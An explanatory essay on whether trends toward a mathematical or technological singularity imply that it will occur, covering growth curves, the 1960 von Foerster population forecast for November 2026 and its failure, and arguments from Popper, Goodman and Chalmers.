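# Does a trend toward a singularity mean the singularity will happen?

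## What is a trend toward a singularity?

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a formula stops giving a finite answer, as 1/x does at x = 0. Some quantities in history have grown along curves that, if extended, reach infinity on a date that can be calculated from the formula. Growth along such a curve is a trend toward a singularity. Researchers have fitted these curves to world population, gross world product (GWP, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year), lists of historical milestones and, recently, measures of what AI can do. In debates on technology, "singularity" also has a looser meaning, an explosive change that some people expect around such a date, usually caused by AI.

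The growth of population, output and technology is also a megatrend, a large and long-lived direction of change across a society or the world. Extrapolation means extending the pattern in past data beyond the last data point. Realisation means that the event the trend points to happens. Extrapolating a trend requires only a formula, but judging how much evidence the result provides for realisation is harder and depends partly on the kind of curve.

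### Three kinds of growth

Exponential growth adds a constant percentage each year. Its formula is y = y₀·e^(rt), where y₀ is the starting value, r the growth rate and t the time in years. The doubling time stays the same, and the curve steepens without limit but has a finite value on every date.

Logistic growth, the S-curve, is almost exponential at first, then slows and levels off as it approaches a ceiling K. Its formula is y = K/(1 + c·e^(−rt)), where c sets the starting point. Growth per year is greatest halfway to the ceiling, at the inflection point, and falls after that.

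Hyperbolic growth follows y = C/(t_c − t), where C is a constant and t_c is a date. As t approaches t_c, the denominator approaches zero and y goes to infinity. The percentage growth rate rises as y grows, so each doubling takes less time than the last. Any growth with shrinking doubling times is superexponential, and hyperbolic growth is the best-known case.

The equations for growth that levels off at a ceiling and growth that runs to infinity can differ only in the sign of one term. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) starts from the exponential rule, in which the amount added each year is proportional to the current amount, y. Subtracting a term proportional to y², as Verhulst did to represent resources running out, gives the logistic curve, which levels off. If the same term is added instead, the curve runs to infinity at a finite date.

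The three curves below all start at 1 and all reach 2 in year 100.

| Year | Exponential | Logistic (ceiling 10) | Hyperbolic (y) | 1/y for the hyperbolic curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.000 |
| 50 | 1.41 | 1.43 | 1.33 | 0.750 |
| 100 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.500 |
| 150 | 2.83 | 2.73 | 4.00 | 0.250 |
| 175 | 3.36 | 3.15 | 8.00 | 0.125 |
| 190 | 3.73 | 3.42 | 20.0 | 0.050 |
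| 199 | 3.97 | 3.58 | 200 | 0.005 |
| 200 | 4.00 | 3.60 | infinite | 0 |
| 400 | 16.0 | 7.40 | no meaningful value | −1.000 |

In year 50, the highest and lowest curves differ by only about 7%, and the lowest is the one that reaches a singularity. Someone with rough data from the first century could not tell the three curves apart. Even in year 200, the logistic curve looks much like the exponential one, because its inflection point is about 70 years later.

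### The equation and its date

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, writes the general case as

y' = s·y^(1+B)

where y' is the amount added per year, s is a positive constant and B is the scale effect. Dividing both sides by y gives the percentage growth rate, s·y^B, which makes the role of B plain. If B is zero, size has no influence on the growth rate and growth is exponential. If B is 1, a world twice as large grows at twice the percentage rate.

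Roodman takes his explanation of why size affects growth from the 1960 paper that first fitted this equation to world population. Two separate groups that each grow by 1% a year also grow by 1% when counted together, so exponential growth requires no contact between their members. But people affect one another: they compete for land, which slows growth as numbers rise, and they copy each other's inventions, which speeds it up. A positive B means that copying has the larger effect.

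To solve the equation, look at y^(−B), a quantity that shrinks as y grows. Its change per year is −B·y^(−B−1)·y', and substituting the equation for y' leaves just −sB, a constant. So y^(−B) loses the same amount every year:

y^(−B) = y₀^(−B) − sB·t

which rearranges to

y = (y₀^(−B) − sB·t)^(−1/B)

Because y^(−B) starts above zero and falls by a fixed amount each year, it must reach zero, which it does at t_c = y₀^(−B)/(sB). At that point, y is infinite. This holds for any positive B. The time left until then is 1/(B·g) years, where g is today's growth rate.

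The hyperbolic curve in the table has B = 1 and starts at 0.5% a year, so it reaches infinity in 200 years. Its first doubling takes 100 years, the next 50, then 25, then 12.5, with each doubling taking half of the remaining time. The sum 100 + 50 + 25 + 12.5 + ... gets arbitrarily close to 200 but never exceeds it, so infinitely many doublings fit into 200 years. The growth rate depends only on the time left, so it is 1% a year with a century to go and 10% with a decade to go. *1960*, a Slate Star Codex blog post by Scott Alexander, gives an example on a historical scale. A population of 100 million in AD 1 doubles in 1,000 years, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the population becomes infinite by about the year 2000.

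A smaller B postpones the date without removing it. Each doubling takes 2^(−B) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 100 years, growth reaches infinity in 341 years with B = 0.5, about 1,500 years with B = 0.1 and about 14,500 years with B = 0.01. Roodman's preferred estimate for the world economy is 0.55. Exponential growth also passes every level eventually, but there is no date by which it has passed them all. The economist Robert Solow thought this difference mattered a good deal, and joked that exceeding any bound eventually is quite different from exceeding it "before Christmas" (Roodman 2020, *Modeling the Human Trajectory*).

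### A straight line heading for zero

People are bad at judging by eye whether a steep curve is exponential or hyperbolic. The difference is easier to see in a plot of 1/y. If y = C/(t_c − t), then 1/y = (t_c − t)/C, which falls by the same amount every year, as in the last column of the table. The plot is a straight line that crosses zero at t_c, the date of the singularity. For exponential growth, 1/y approaches zero but never reaches it, and for logistic growth, it levels off at 1/K.

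Physicists routinely use 1/y plots for phase transitions, but Yakovenko knew of no demographic paper with one. The plot also shows early when a quantity departs from its hyperbola, because the points rise above the line, as those for world population have done since about 2000. The more common method is to plot the logarithm of y against the logarithm of the time remaining, which requires the analyst to choose the end date before drawing the graph. The 1/y plot doesn't require an end date, but it gives a straight line only when B is 1. For other values of B, the analyst must plot y^(−B) instead, and so must choose B first.

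### Faster than exponential, and still finite

With the equation above, all superexponential growth reaches infinity at a finite time, but this isn't true of every equation. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) considers growth in which the amount added per year is y·log(y). The growth rate rises forever and the curve overtakes every exponential, but it stays finite on every date.

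Suppose a quantity's successive doubling times are 100, 50, 33, 25 and 20 years, and so on, with the nth doubling taking 100/n years. Each doubling is faster than the last, but the total time grows without limit, so the quantity never becomes infinite. Shortening doubling times therefore don't establish a finite date for a singularity unless they shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite.

Ord adds that feedback in the physical world works in rounds, with somebody building a better tool and then using it to build the next. If each round takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many rounds fit before any date, so no singularity can occur, however large the gain per round. A 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff avoids this limit by letting the rounds shorten. Computers do the research that doubles computer speed, so each doubling takes half as long as the last. The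 first takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes half a year, and speed becomes infinite after four years. If the rounds eventually stopped shortening, the model would still give enormous growth, but speed would never become infinite.

### What people mean by "singularity"

Anders Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, found nine meanings of the term in the literature.

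| Meaning | What it refers to |
|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it |
| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the making of still better technology |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop |
| Emergence of superintelligence | Minds beyond the human level come into existence |
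| Prediction horizon | Change makes the future impossible to foresee from present knowledge |
| Phase transition | Life or society shifts to a new form of organisation |
| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection brings higher payoffs and more instability, and ends in a crisis |
| Inflection point | Growth on a logistic curve turns from speeding up to slowing down |
| Infinite progress | The rate of progress in some field becomes infinite in finite time |

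Only infinite progress is a singularity in the mathematical sense, and Sandberg found that few people, if any, think it plausible. The inflection point is nearly the opposite, because it is where acceleration ends. Two writers can therefore agree that a singularity is near while one expects change to keep accelerating and the other expects it to slow.

Very fast growth and infinite growth are also easy to confuse. The economists Aghion, Jones and Jones, writing on AI and growth, call it a Type I explosion when growth rates rise without limit but stay finite on any date, and a Type II explosion when output becomes infinite in finite time. They note that authors who name a year for the singularity differ on which type they mean. Ray Kurzweil, whose books made the idea popular, has been read both ways. Slate Star Codex describes him as taking the infinity very seriously, whereas Aghion, Jones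 and Jones read him as expecting Type I. Their reading seems more accurate, since Ord quotes Kurzweil doubting that a finite world could yield infinite knowledge.

An intelligence explosion doesn't require anything to become infinite either. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines it as an AI-driven speed-up that fits years of advances in AI into months or less. In the paper's analysis, whether this happens depends on r, the returns to research effort once AI does all the research. While r is above 1, the AI workforce grows fast enough to more than offset the rising difficulty of finding new ideas, and progress accelerates. When r is below 1, progress slows, so an explosion could start and later stop if r fell.

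So the objection that nothing real can become infinite is true of people and goods, but it does not apply to most of the nine meanings. Sandberg draws a comparison with the theory of gravity, where physicists treat infinities as marking the limits of their equations, not as a reason to discard them. Similarly, a growth model may fit centuries of data well and fail only near the date when it reaches infinity, because a factor it omits becomes dominant.

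### Three separate claims

Someone who says the world is on trend for a singularity may be claiming up to three things: that the data have followed a certain curve, that the curve will continue, and that the event at its end will happen.

The claim that the data have followed a curve is about the past. Whether it holds depends on the quality of the measurements and on how much better the chosen curve fits than the alternatives. The table shows how little these curves may differ over a long stretch.

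A good fit doesn't guarantee that the trend will continue, because the equation treats s and B as constants, and they can change over time. Ord argues that, unless one assumes the form of the equation, measurements over a limited period can neither confirm a coming singularity nor rule it out. For people or goods, the hyperbola must also fail before the singularity date, so it matters how long before. In the table's example, a quantity has grown 8-fold if it leaves the curve 25 years before that date, and 200-fold if it leaves one year before.

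Realisation also requires the event to follow from the quantity on the graph. In Ord's counterexample, the quantity is a machine's average running time between failures, which goes to infinity when the machine stops making mistakes. The curve reaches its singularity, but the machine has only become 100% reliable at one kind of task. A superintelligence could also arrive without an accelerating trend. In a sketch that Sandberg takes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, machine intelligence rises in a straight line from a very low level, attracts little notice, and then crosses the narrow range of human ability in a short time.

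Even when a quantity is closely linked to an event, the event may not be the one people expect. Roodman interprets the infinity in the GWP curve only as a direction. He thinks output might grow enormously, most plausibly through AI, or collapse if growth destroys something it depends on, such as natural resources.

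## What became of the population singularity forecast for November 2026?

Most dates extrapolated from accelerating curves are still in the future, but one of the oldest has passed. *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) fitted a hyperbola to world population, calculated that it would reach infinity in late 2026, and named Friday 13 November as the day. On that day, the population was about 8.3 billion and growing by less than 1% a year. Even so, the formula had stayed fairly close to the actual population for more than 30 years after it was published.

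### The 1960 paper

Heinz von Foerster was an Austrian-American physicist at the University of Illinois and a leader in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves. He and his co-authors began with what they called productivity, births minus deaths per person per year. As fruit flies in a milk bottle or bacteria in a dish multiply, they compete more for food, so productivity falls and the population follows a logistic curve.

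The authors thought humans might be different because they can communicate. In the terms of game theory, creatures that can't communicate play against one another, and what one gains another mostly loses. People can form coalitions, and if everyone cooperates, the population is in effect a single player with nature as its opponent. A larger coalition may be better at reducing dangers and improving living conditions, so productivity could rise with numbers. The authors wrote this as

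a = a₀·N^(1/k)

where a is productivity, N is the population, and a₀ and k are constants to find from data. This is the equation y' = s·y^(1+B) with a scale effect B of 1/k. Its solution is

N = K/τ^k

where τ is the number of years left until the singularity and K is another constant.

To test the idea, they collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, leaving out any that seemed to copy another. They used world totals partly because migration then has less influence on the numbers. The method of least squares, which picks the constants that make the squared errors as small as possible, gave these values:

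| Constant | Fitted value |
|---|---|
| Date of the singularity | AD 2026.87 ± 5.50 years |
| K | (1.79 ± 0.14) × 10^11 |
| k | 0.990 ± 0.009 |

The typical error was about 7%. With k so close to 1, B is about 1.01, so the curve is almost exactly the simple hyperbola C/(t_c − t).

The paper's subtitle made the forecast conditional. Population would approach infinity in November 2026 "if it grows as it has grown" over the past two millennia. The authors expected technology to go on feeding people, as it had for 100 generations, so they predicted that their great-great-grandchildren would not starve but "be squeezed to death". To prevent this, they proposed a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold the population at a chosen level. Population stays constant when yearly births per person equal one divided by the average life span. In 1960, this meant cutting the birth rate by about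 half, to slightly more than two children per family.

According to TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960), von Foerster didn't really believe that the population would become infinite. He used the equation to draw attention to his point that an ever-accelerating population must run into trouble, and he favoured heavy taxes on families with more than two children.

### How firm was the date?

The decimal in 2026.87 falls in mid-November, but the exact day was chosen as a joke. 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. The forecast's error range runs from mid-2021 to mid-2032, so it hasn't ended yet, but even the latest date doesn't fit the current population. With the same K and k, a curve that reached infinity in mid-2032 would put about 33 billion people on Earth in November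 2026, four times the real number.

The range of 5.5 years was also too narrow, because it covers only the uncertainty in the date if the formula is right. Other curves of the same family fit nearly as well. The physics blog post *End of the world in 2026* gives an example with k = 1.17 and a singularity around 2100. If that curve passes through the 1958 population of about 2.9 billion, it gives only 6.2 billion for 2026, which is too low. The physicists Johansen and Sornette, whose work Yakovenko discusses, later fitted data up to 2000 with end dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050, and the exponent they needed changed only from 0.88 to 1.14. Small differences in the exponent, well within what rough historical data allow, can therefore move the date by decades.

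Von Foerster and his co-authors had a different argument for trusting the date. They calculated that Charlemagne, using the population figures available to him, would have predicted it to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They put the error in 1960 at about 10 years, with an extrapolation only 4% beyond the last data point.

Much of the forecast's apparent improvement comes from the shrinking time left before the predicted date, which fell from more than 1,200 years in Charlemagne's time to fewer than 70 when the forecast was published. In each case, the error is between about a seventh and a quarter of the time left. The figure of 4% is also misleading, because it counts calendar years since the time of Christ. Measured in doublings, the extrapolation was infinitely long, because the curve doubles infinitely many times before the predicted date.

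The authors also ran the formula backwards, partly for fun. It gives about 200,000 people a million years ago and a single person, a hypothetical Adam, about 200 billion years ago, long before astronomers think the universe began. They explained that the assumption of communication loses its meaning that far back. So they accepted that the formula stops working at some point in the past, but the 2026 date depended on it continuing to work for the next 66 years.

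### Jokes, letters and later checks

Readers disagreed about whether the paper was serious. Walt Kelly put it into his comic strip *Pogo*, and many commentators took it for a satire on fears about population. The historian Alan MacEachern, in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, went through von Foerster's papers and found support for several readings. An early version of the paper said humanity would "choke" to death. Von Foerster had trained as a magician, never stepped out of character in public, and never wrote about demography again. When *Science* sent him a letter it planned to print, he took it for an attack and wrote a withering reply. Just before publication, he learned that the letter was a joke and had to rewrite his reply in a hurry.

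Other letters were serious. Mathematicians and demographers called the work "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd", MacEachern writes in SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), and the authors defended both their mathematics and their conclusions. One objection was that a population can't double in less than the nine months of a pregnancy. This is correct and rules out an infinite population. But on the authors' curve, each doubling takes roughly half the time left before the singularity, so the curve would not reach this limit until about 2025.

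Birth rates set a stricter limit that applies much sooner. Around 1960, the world had about 35 births a year for every 1,000 people. At that rate, the population could not grow by more than 3.5% a year even if nobody died, and the formula's growth rate passes 3.5% in the late 1990s. Staying on the curve after that would have required a higher birth rate than in 1960.

In 1962, the public health expert Harold Dorn wrote that the forecast would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability". Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026) reprints the remark from a retrospective in *Science*. The forecast did prove unreliable, but this took longer to show than Dorn expected.

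In 1962 the same authors published *"Projections" versus "Forecasts" in Human Population Studies*. Demographers use "projection" for what follows from a set of assumptions and "forecast" for what the author expects to happen. By that standard, the subtitle of the 1960 paper is a projection, while the main title, which readers have mostly remembered, looks like a forecast because it gives a day and month.

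Two later checks also appeared in *Science*, James Serrin's *Is Doomsday on Target?* (1975) and Umpleby's *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule* (1987). Both are listed in Umpleby's *Papers on World Population*, and their titles suggest how the formula was doing. From the 1960s to the 1980s, textbooks on genetics, ecology and demography also cited the formula, usually uncritically. The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026) describes two political uses. A witness from the chemical industry cited the formula to a Canadian parliamentary committee in 1963 as a reason to use pesticides, and it came up in a US Supreme Court abortion case in 1971 as evidence that the government had no strong interest in a larger population.

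### The formula against the record

Anyone can repeat the check by putting a year into N = K/τ^k with the paper's constants. The formula implies a growth rate of k/τ, or 0.99 divided by the number of years left before November 2026.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Recorded (billions) | Growth rate in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.7% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 2.1% |
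| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.7% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 3.7% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 5.9% |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.8 | 14% |

For the first three decades, the world had more people than the formula predicted, with a gap of about 13% in 1970. Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth’s Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) quotes the economist Javier Birchenall, who found that professional demographers' projections repeatedly fell short in the 1960s and 1970s and that hyperbolic growth consistently predicted population better. The real population didn't drop below the curve until around 1993, halfway between the paper's publication and the date it forecast. After that the gap grew quickly, and by 2020 the formula was too high by a factor of more than three.

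The growth rate of world population had already peaked at about 2.3% in 1963, three years after the paper came out, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction*. On a hyperbola the growth rate must keep rising, so the trend broke about 30 years before the total population fell below the curve.

The delay occurred because the population had built up a lead over the formula. In 1963 the formula required growth of only 1.6% a year, and the world was growing considerably faster. The required rate caught up with the actual rate in the mid-1970s, at about 1.9%, and the lead then took nearly two decades to disappear. Umpleby's 1987 title was accurate, since the world then had about 5 billion people and the formula gives 4.7 billion. But by then the totals were a poor guide to where the population was heading, because the growth rate had been falling for over 20 years.

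### Why growth slowed

Demographers call the cause the demographic transition, the change from high death and birth rates to low ones. Death rates usually fall first, and birth rates follow, often several decades later. In between, the population grows very fast.

By 1960, better medicine, sanitation and food production had cut death rates in much of the world while birth rates stayed high, so growth ran above the forecast curve. Growth later fell below the curve because birth rates fell too, as contraception became easier to get, more women went to school and took paid work, people moved to cities, and families chose to have fewer children.

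The world's birth rate is now slightly less than half of what it was in 1960, which is the cut the paper proposed. This happened mostly without a peoplo-stat, although China's one-child policy, in force from 1979 to 2015, was a coercive version of one. The population is still growing, partly because people now live longer, which lowers the birth rate needed to keep numbers constant, and partly because many people are of childbearing age.

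The demographic transition broke one link in the mechanism behind the curve. More people produce more inventions, inventions raise output, and output supports more people. For most of history, the last step was nearly automatic because most people lived near subsistence, so extra food meant that more children survived. In the 20th century, output kept rising and even sped up in many countries, but richer families had fewer children than they could afford. Cooperation and technology had not failed, and resources had not run out, as Malthusians had expected they would. The equation had no term for how many children people want, because over the 2,000 years of data this had never slowed growth for long.

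Scott Alexander's essay *1960* applies the same reasoning to economic growth. World output had also been doubling in less and less time until around 1960, when the doubling times stopped shrinking. Alexander calls this the year the singularity was "cancelled", and blames population. Inventions come from people, so when population growth stopped accelerating, technological progress stopped accelerating too. Machines replaced some of the missing labour, but, as he puts it, tractors can't invent things. Wealth had once led to more people, and so to more inventors, but now it mostly paid for more schooling and goods. He adds that AI might restore the link between wealth and invention if money could buy artificial researchers, at least until another bottleneck appeared.

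Alexander says population left its hyperbolic path in 1961. That is about right for the growth rate, but total population stayed above the curve for another three decades. His explanation for the economy is less secure than his explanation for population. The number of researchers doesn't have to follow the number of people, since a country can send a larger share of its population into research. He acknowledges that rich countries did so while new ideas became harder to find. The evidence for population is much more direct, because countries count births and deaths.

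### Was there one curve at all?

Birchenall thinks the mathematics of 1960 was sound and that the mistake was to treat an exceptional period as normal. He writes that an observer in 200 BC who extended Neolithic trends would have expected today's population by the year 1000. This is a counterexample to the story about Charlemagne, since it shows that some past observers would have been wildly wrong even if others might have come close to 2026.

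Yakovenko, who refitted the population record in 2025 with data from 10,000 BC to 2023, comes to a similar conclusion. He found no single curve for the whole of history:

| Period | Kind of growth | Where the curve leads |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–3000 BC | Roughly exponential, tripling in about 3,000 years | No singularity |
| 3000 BC–AD 1700 | Slowly superexponential | Singularity in 3130 |
| 1700–2000 | Hyperbolic | Singularity in 2030 |
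| Since 2000 | Slower than the hyperbola | A peak, in his formula |

If the second curve had continued, the world would have about 0.8 billion people today. Instead, around 1693, the number of people added per year quadrupled. A forecaster with Yakovenko's data up to 1700 would have put the singularity in 3130, more than 1,000 years after the date forecast in 1960. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that Elizabeth I could have predicted that date to within 110 years. The two analyses use different estimates for the early centuries, when nobody counted the world's population, so the disagreement is partly about data. But if Yakovenko is right, most of the apparent support for the 2026 date in 2,000 years of data came from the last 300 years.

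He attributes the change around 1700 to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. His evidence is that atmospheric carbon dioxide rose linearly with population from 1700 to 2000, by about 18 parts per million for every extra billion people. This is good evidence that the two grew together, but weaker evidence that fossil fuels started the acceleration, because most of the world still burned wood in 1700 and a larger population burns more fuel whatever caused it to grow.

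### A predicted peak in 2030

To describe the bend in the 1/N plot after 2000, Yakovenko borrowed a formula from quantum physics, where two curves that seem about to cross sometimes turn away from each other. In place of the years left, τ, he put √(τ² + 32²), which gives

N = C/√(τ² + 32²)

with C = 2.63 × 10^11 and τ counted from 2030. Centuries before the date, the 32 makes almost no difference and the curve is a hyperbola. At the date itself τ is zero, and the population is C/32, or about 8.2 billion, where the hyperbola would be infinite. His full fit has a peak of 8.23 billion in 2030.

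He also gives a reason for the cutoff, arguing that the time the population would take to grow by a factor of about 2.7 at its current rate can't fall much below a human life span. On the hyperbola, that time had fallen from 300 years to less than a lifetime. In his formula, the minimum is 64 years. The argument makes it plausible that growth had to leave the hyperbola around now, but it doesn't explain why the population should then peak, or when.

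Recent counts already conflict with the height of this peak. *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026) gives a population of around 8.3 billion, citing the United Nations. Yakovenko used World Bank figures, which run slightly lower, but that series also reaches nearly 8.3 billion in 2026 if its 2023 count of 8.06 billion grows by about 70 million people a year. His formula's total is off by only about 1%, but its growth rate for 2026 is roughly 0.4%, about half the actual rate.

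The predicted decline after the peak is much harder to believe. The formula is symmetrical because it depends on τ², so the population must fall as fast as it rose, losing 2.4 billion people in 32 years to reach 5.82 billion in 2062. Slightly more than 60 million people die each year at present, so 32 years without births would remove about 2 billion. Deaths will increase as the population ages, but a fall of 2.4 billion would still require an almost complete stop to births or some catastrophe. The symmetry comes from the mathematics he borrowed, and population data from before a peak cannot test it.

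The United Nations instead expects the population to rise to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then decline slightly by 2100 (*World Population Prospects 2024*). Hektoen International (2026) still gave this as the UN's expectation in March 2026. Demographers make such forecasts by projecting births and deaths for each age group. Over one or two decades, this method is far more reliable than a fitted curve, because most of the people who will be alive in 2040 have already been born. Forecasts six decades ahead depend heavily on how many children people not yet born will choose to have.

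Yakovenko points out that the UN has been lowering its forecasts and moving the peak closer, and that his date is roughly compatible with low scenarios in which birth rates fall faster than expected. He also accepts that the peak may come a decade or two after 2030. Falling birth rates make a peak in the 2040s possible, though that would still be much earlier than in the UN's central projection. But such a peak would be little evidence for his curve, whose growth rate was already below the actual rate in 2023, the last year of the data he fitted.

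## Does a trend by itself give reason to expect its endpoint?

The 1960 population forecast failed because families began to choose fewer children, and its equation had no term for that choice. The philosopher Karl Popper had already described this kind of mistake in *The Poverty of Historicism*, first published in 1944. He used "historicism" to mean the belief that history obeys its own laws and moves towards a necessary end. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he counted Plato's theory that cities inevitably decay and Marx's prediction of communism as examples.

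### Laws and trends

A law of nature holds wherever its conditions are met, and anyone can test it on new cases. A trend is a record of what happened over some period. Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism* gives Popper's example of a thread that breaks. Threads of this kind break under more than one pound. Somebody hung two pounds on this one, so it broke. The explanation needs both a law and facts about the particular case, which Popper called initial conditions.

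Trends depend on initial conditions too, but people easily overlook these conditions because they may stay the same for a long time. Marx saw a trend towards the accumulation of means of production, such as machines and factories. Popper replied that nobody should expect the trend to continue in a rapidly shrinking population. He used the term "absolute trend" for a trend that people treat as unconditional, and he called a forecast based on such a trend a prophecy.

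The subtitle of the 1960 paper included the condition "if it grows as it has grown", which only assumes that the trend continues. Population will become infinite if it stays on a curve that becomes infinite, but nobody can tell from this what to watch for. A more useful condition would have been "if extra food keeps turning into extra children". Demographers could have checked this every year, and would have seen it begin to fail in the 1960s.

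Popper also doubted that anyone could establish a law of historical development, because history happens only once. Watching a single caterpillar, however carefully, won't teach anyone that caterpillars turn into butterflies. This is a serious problem for a curve fitted to all of world history. It is less serious for the mechanism behind the curve, because researchers can compare many countries to find out whether richer parents have fewer children, or whether larger populations produce more inventions.

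Popper also argued that nobody can predict the course of history, because new knowledge changes society and nobody can know today what people will discover only later. If this argument held without exception, it would rule out any forecast of a technological singularity. But people can sometimes predict the pace of discovery without knowing what the discoveries will be. For decades, chip makers correctly expected the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years (Moore's law), although they had not yet invented the methods for doing it. LePoire, in *Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity*, describes the forecast as almost self-fulfilling, because competing companies could all plan around it. That makes Moore's law a conditional trend in Popper's sense, since it lasted only while companies were willing to pay for the next step.

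In his 1957 preface, quoted in Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?*, Popper accepts predictions that certain developments will take place under certain conditions.

### Many curves fit the same past

Even when conditions stay the same, it can be unclear which pattern a trend will follow. If you mark points on a circle and join every pair with a straight line, the lines divide the inside of the circle into regions. One, two, three, four and five points give 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions. Doubling would give 32 for six points, but there are at most 31. Ten points give at most 256, half of what doubling would give. The rule is one region, plus one for each line and one for each place where two lines cross. This happens to match doubling for the first five cases. Someone who knew the geometry could have predicted the sixth case correctly without more examples.

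The same problem affects any finite set of data. If a formula passes through all the points, at times t₁, t₂, ..., tₙ, then adding the term c·(t − t₁)(t − t₂)...(t − tₙ) gives a new formula that fits exactly as well, because the term is zero at every data point. By choosing c, one can make the new formula reach any value at any given later date.

If we prefer the simplest formula, our choice depends on the words we start with, as the philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in the 1950s. He invented the colour "grue". With 2050 as the cut-off date, a thing is grue if someone examines it before 2050 and it is green, or if nobody examines it before 2050 and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far has been green, and therefore also grue. But "all emeralds are grue" implies that those first examined in 2050 or later will be blue.

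"Grue" seems artificial because its definition contains a date. But someone who had grown up with "grue" and its opposite, "bleen", would need a date to define "green". The observations fit both descriptions equally well, so they give no reason to prefer "green". Goodman thought the reason was the word's long record of use in earlier predictions.

His answer handles emeralds but is little help with growth curves, because exponential, logistic and hyperbolic formulas are all short and scientists have used all of them successfully. For example, the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis compiled a list of 28 milestones from the Big Bang to the internet and estimated how much change each had brought. His *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012) fits two curves to these estimates. The logistic curve puts the next two milestones in 2033 and 2078. The exponential curve puts them in 2009 and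 2015, and each later gap is about half the one before, so infinitely many milestones would arrive by about 2023. The logistic curve fits a little better, but Modis calls this a weak argument.

Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, fitted a hyperbola to an earlier version of the same list and found a singularity in 2029. Curves fitted to very similar data have given one end date that has passed, one still to come, and no end date in a third case.

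Curves that fit the same past data usually stay close together for a while before they separate, so a trend is better evidence for the next few years than for a distant endpoint. It is the weakest evidence for an infinite endpoint.

### What "absent defeaters" means

The philosopher David Chalmers argued for explosive growth in machine intelligence without extrapolating a curve. He thought trends in computer hardware were a poor guide, because software was the main bottleneck. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human. "AI++" is at least as far above the most intelligent human as that person is above a mouse. His argument has three premises:

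1. People will build AI within centuries.
2. Within decades of the first AI, AI+ will follow.
3. Within decades of the first AI+, AI++ will follow.

The conclusion is that AI++ will exist, roughly within centuries. Chalmers attaches the phrase "absent defeaters" to each premise and to the conclusion.

The third premise comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who reasoned that a machine better than humans at designing machines could design one better than itself. This produces an explosion only if more intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation of machines is 10% more capable than the last, the 49th is more than 100 times as capable as the starting point. But if the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%. Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most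 serious structural obstacle. He still finds proportionate gains plausible, because fairly small differences in ability between human designers seem to make large differences to what they design.

A critic who heard an early version of the argument as a talk thought that "absent defeaters" made it empty. As Rationally Speaking (2009) put it, the phrase meant "absent anything that may get in the way". On that reading, almost any prediction would be safe. Chalmers's paper rules it out by defining a defeater as something that prevents humans or machines from using a capacity they have to create intelligent systems. He divides defeaters into two kinds:

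- Situational defeaters are unfavourable circumstances, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy.
- Motivational defeaters are a lack of desire to take the next step, or a decision to stop others from taking it.

Diminishing returns are not a defeater under this definition, because they would mean that the capacity was missing. If they set in early enough, the argument fails. Its conclusion is therefore a substantive claim, since it could be false even in a world with no wars, shortages or bans.

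The fall in birth rates resembles a motivational defeater. People could still have had large families, but fewer wanted to. Chalmers thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely kind for AI, though he finds it far from obvious that there will be any.

Prinz (2013) points out that the likelihood of AI++ depends on the likelihood of defeaters, such as a war or a ban. Chalmers doesn't estimate how likely these are, and he accepts that considerations internal to AI can't rule them out. Past growth also gives little evidence about them, because it shows only that nothing has stopped the process yet.

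### Four readings of one curve

Most writers on the singularity start from a curve. In 2020, Korotayev and LePoire edited a book on the singularity and Big History, the study of the past from the Big Bang to the present. In *The Singularity in Big History*, they warn that a megatrend towards a singularity does not mean that the singularity will happen. Their contributors' interpretations ranged from a coming technological singularity to growth that levels off, and one contributor saw no pattern.

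In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Ray Kurzweil predicted that the singularity would come in 2045. He accepts that each technology follows an S-curve and stops improving, but he expects a new one to take over each time, keeping overall progress accelerating. Korotayev notes that Kurzweil calls this acceleration exponential, although an exponential curve has no singularity. Kurzweil's date doesn't depend on one, because he chose the year in which he projected that the machine intelligence created would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence. A threshold like this avoids the objection that nothing can become infinite. Reaching it still requires a new technology to be ready every time an old one stops improving, and earlier replacements don't guarantee the next.

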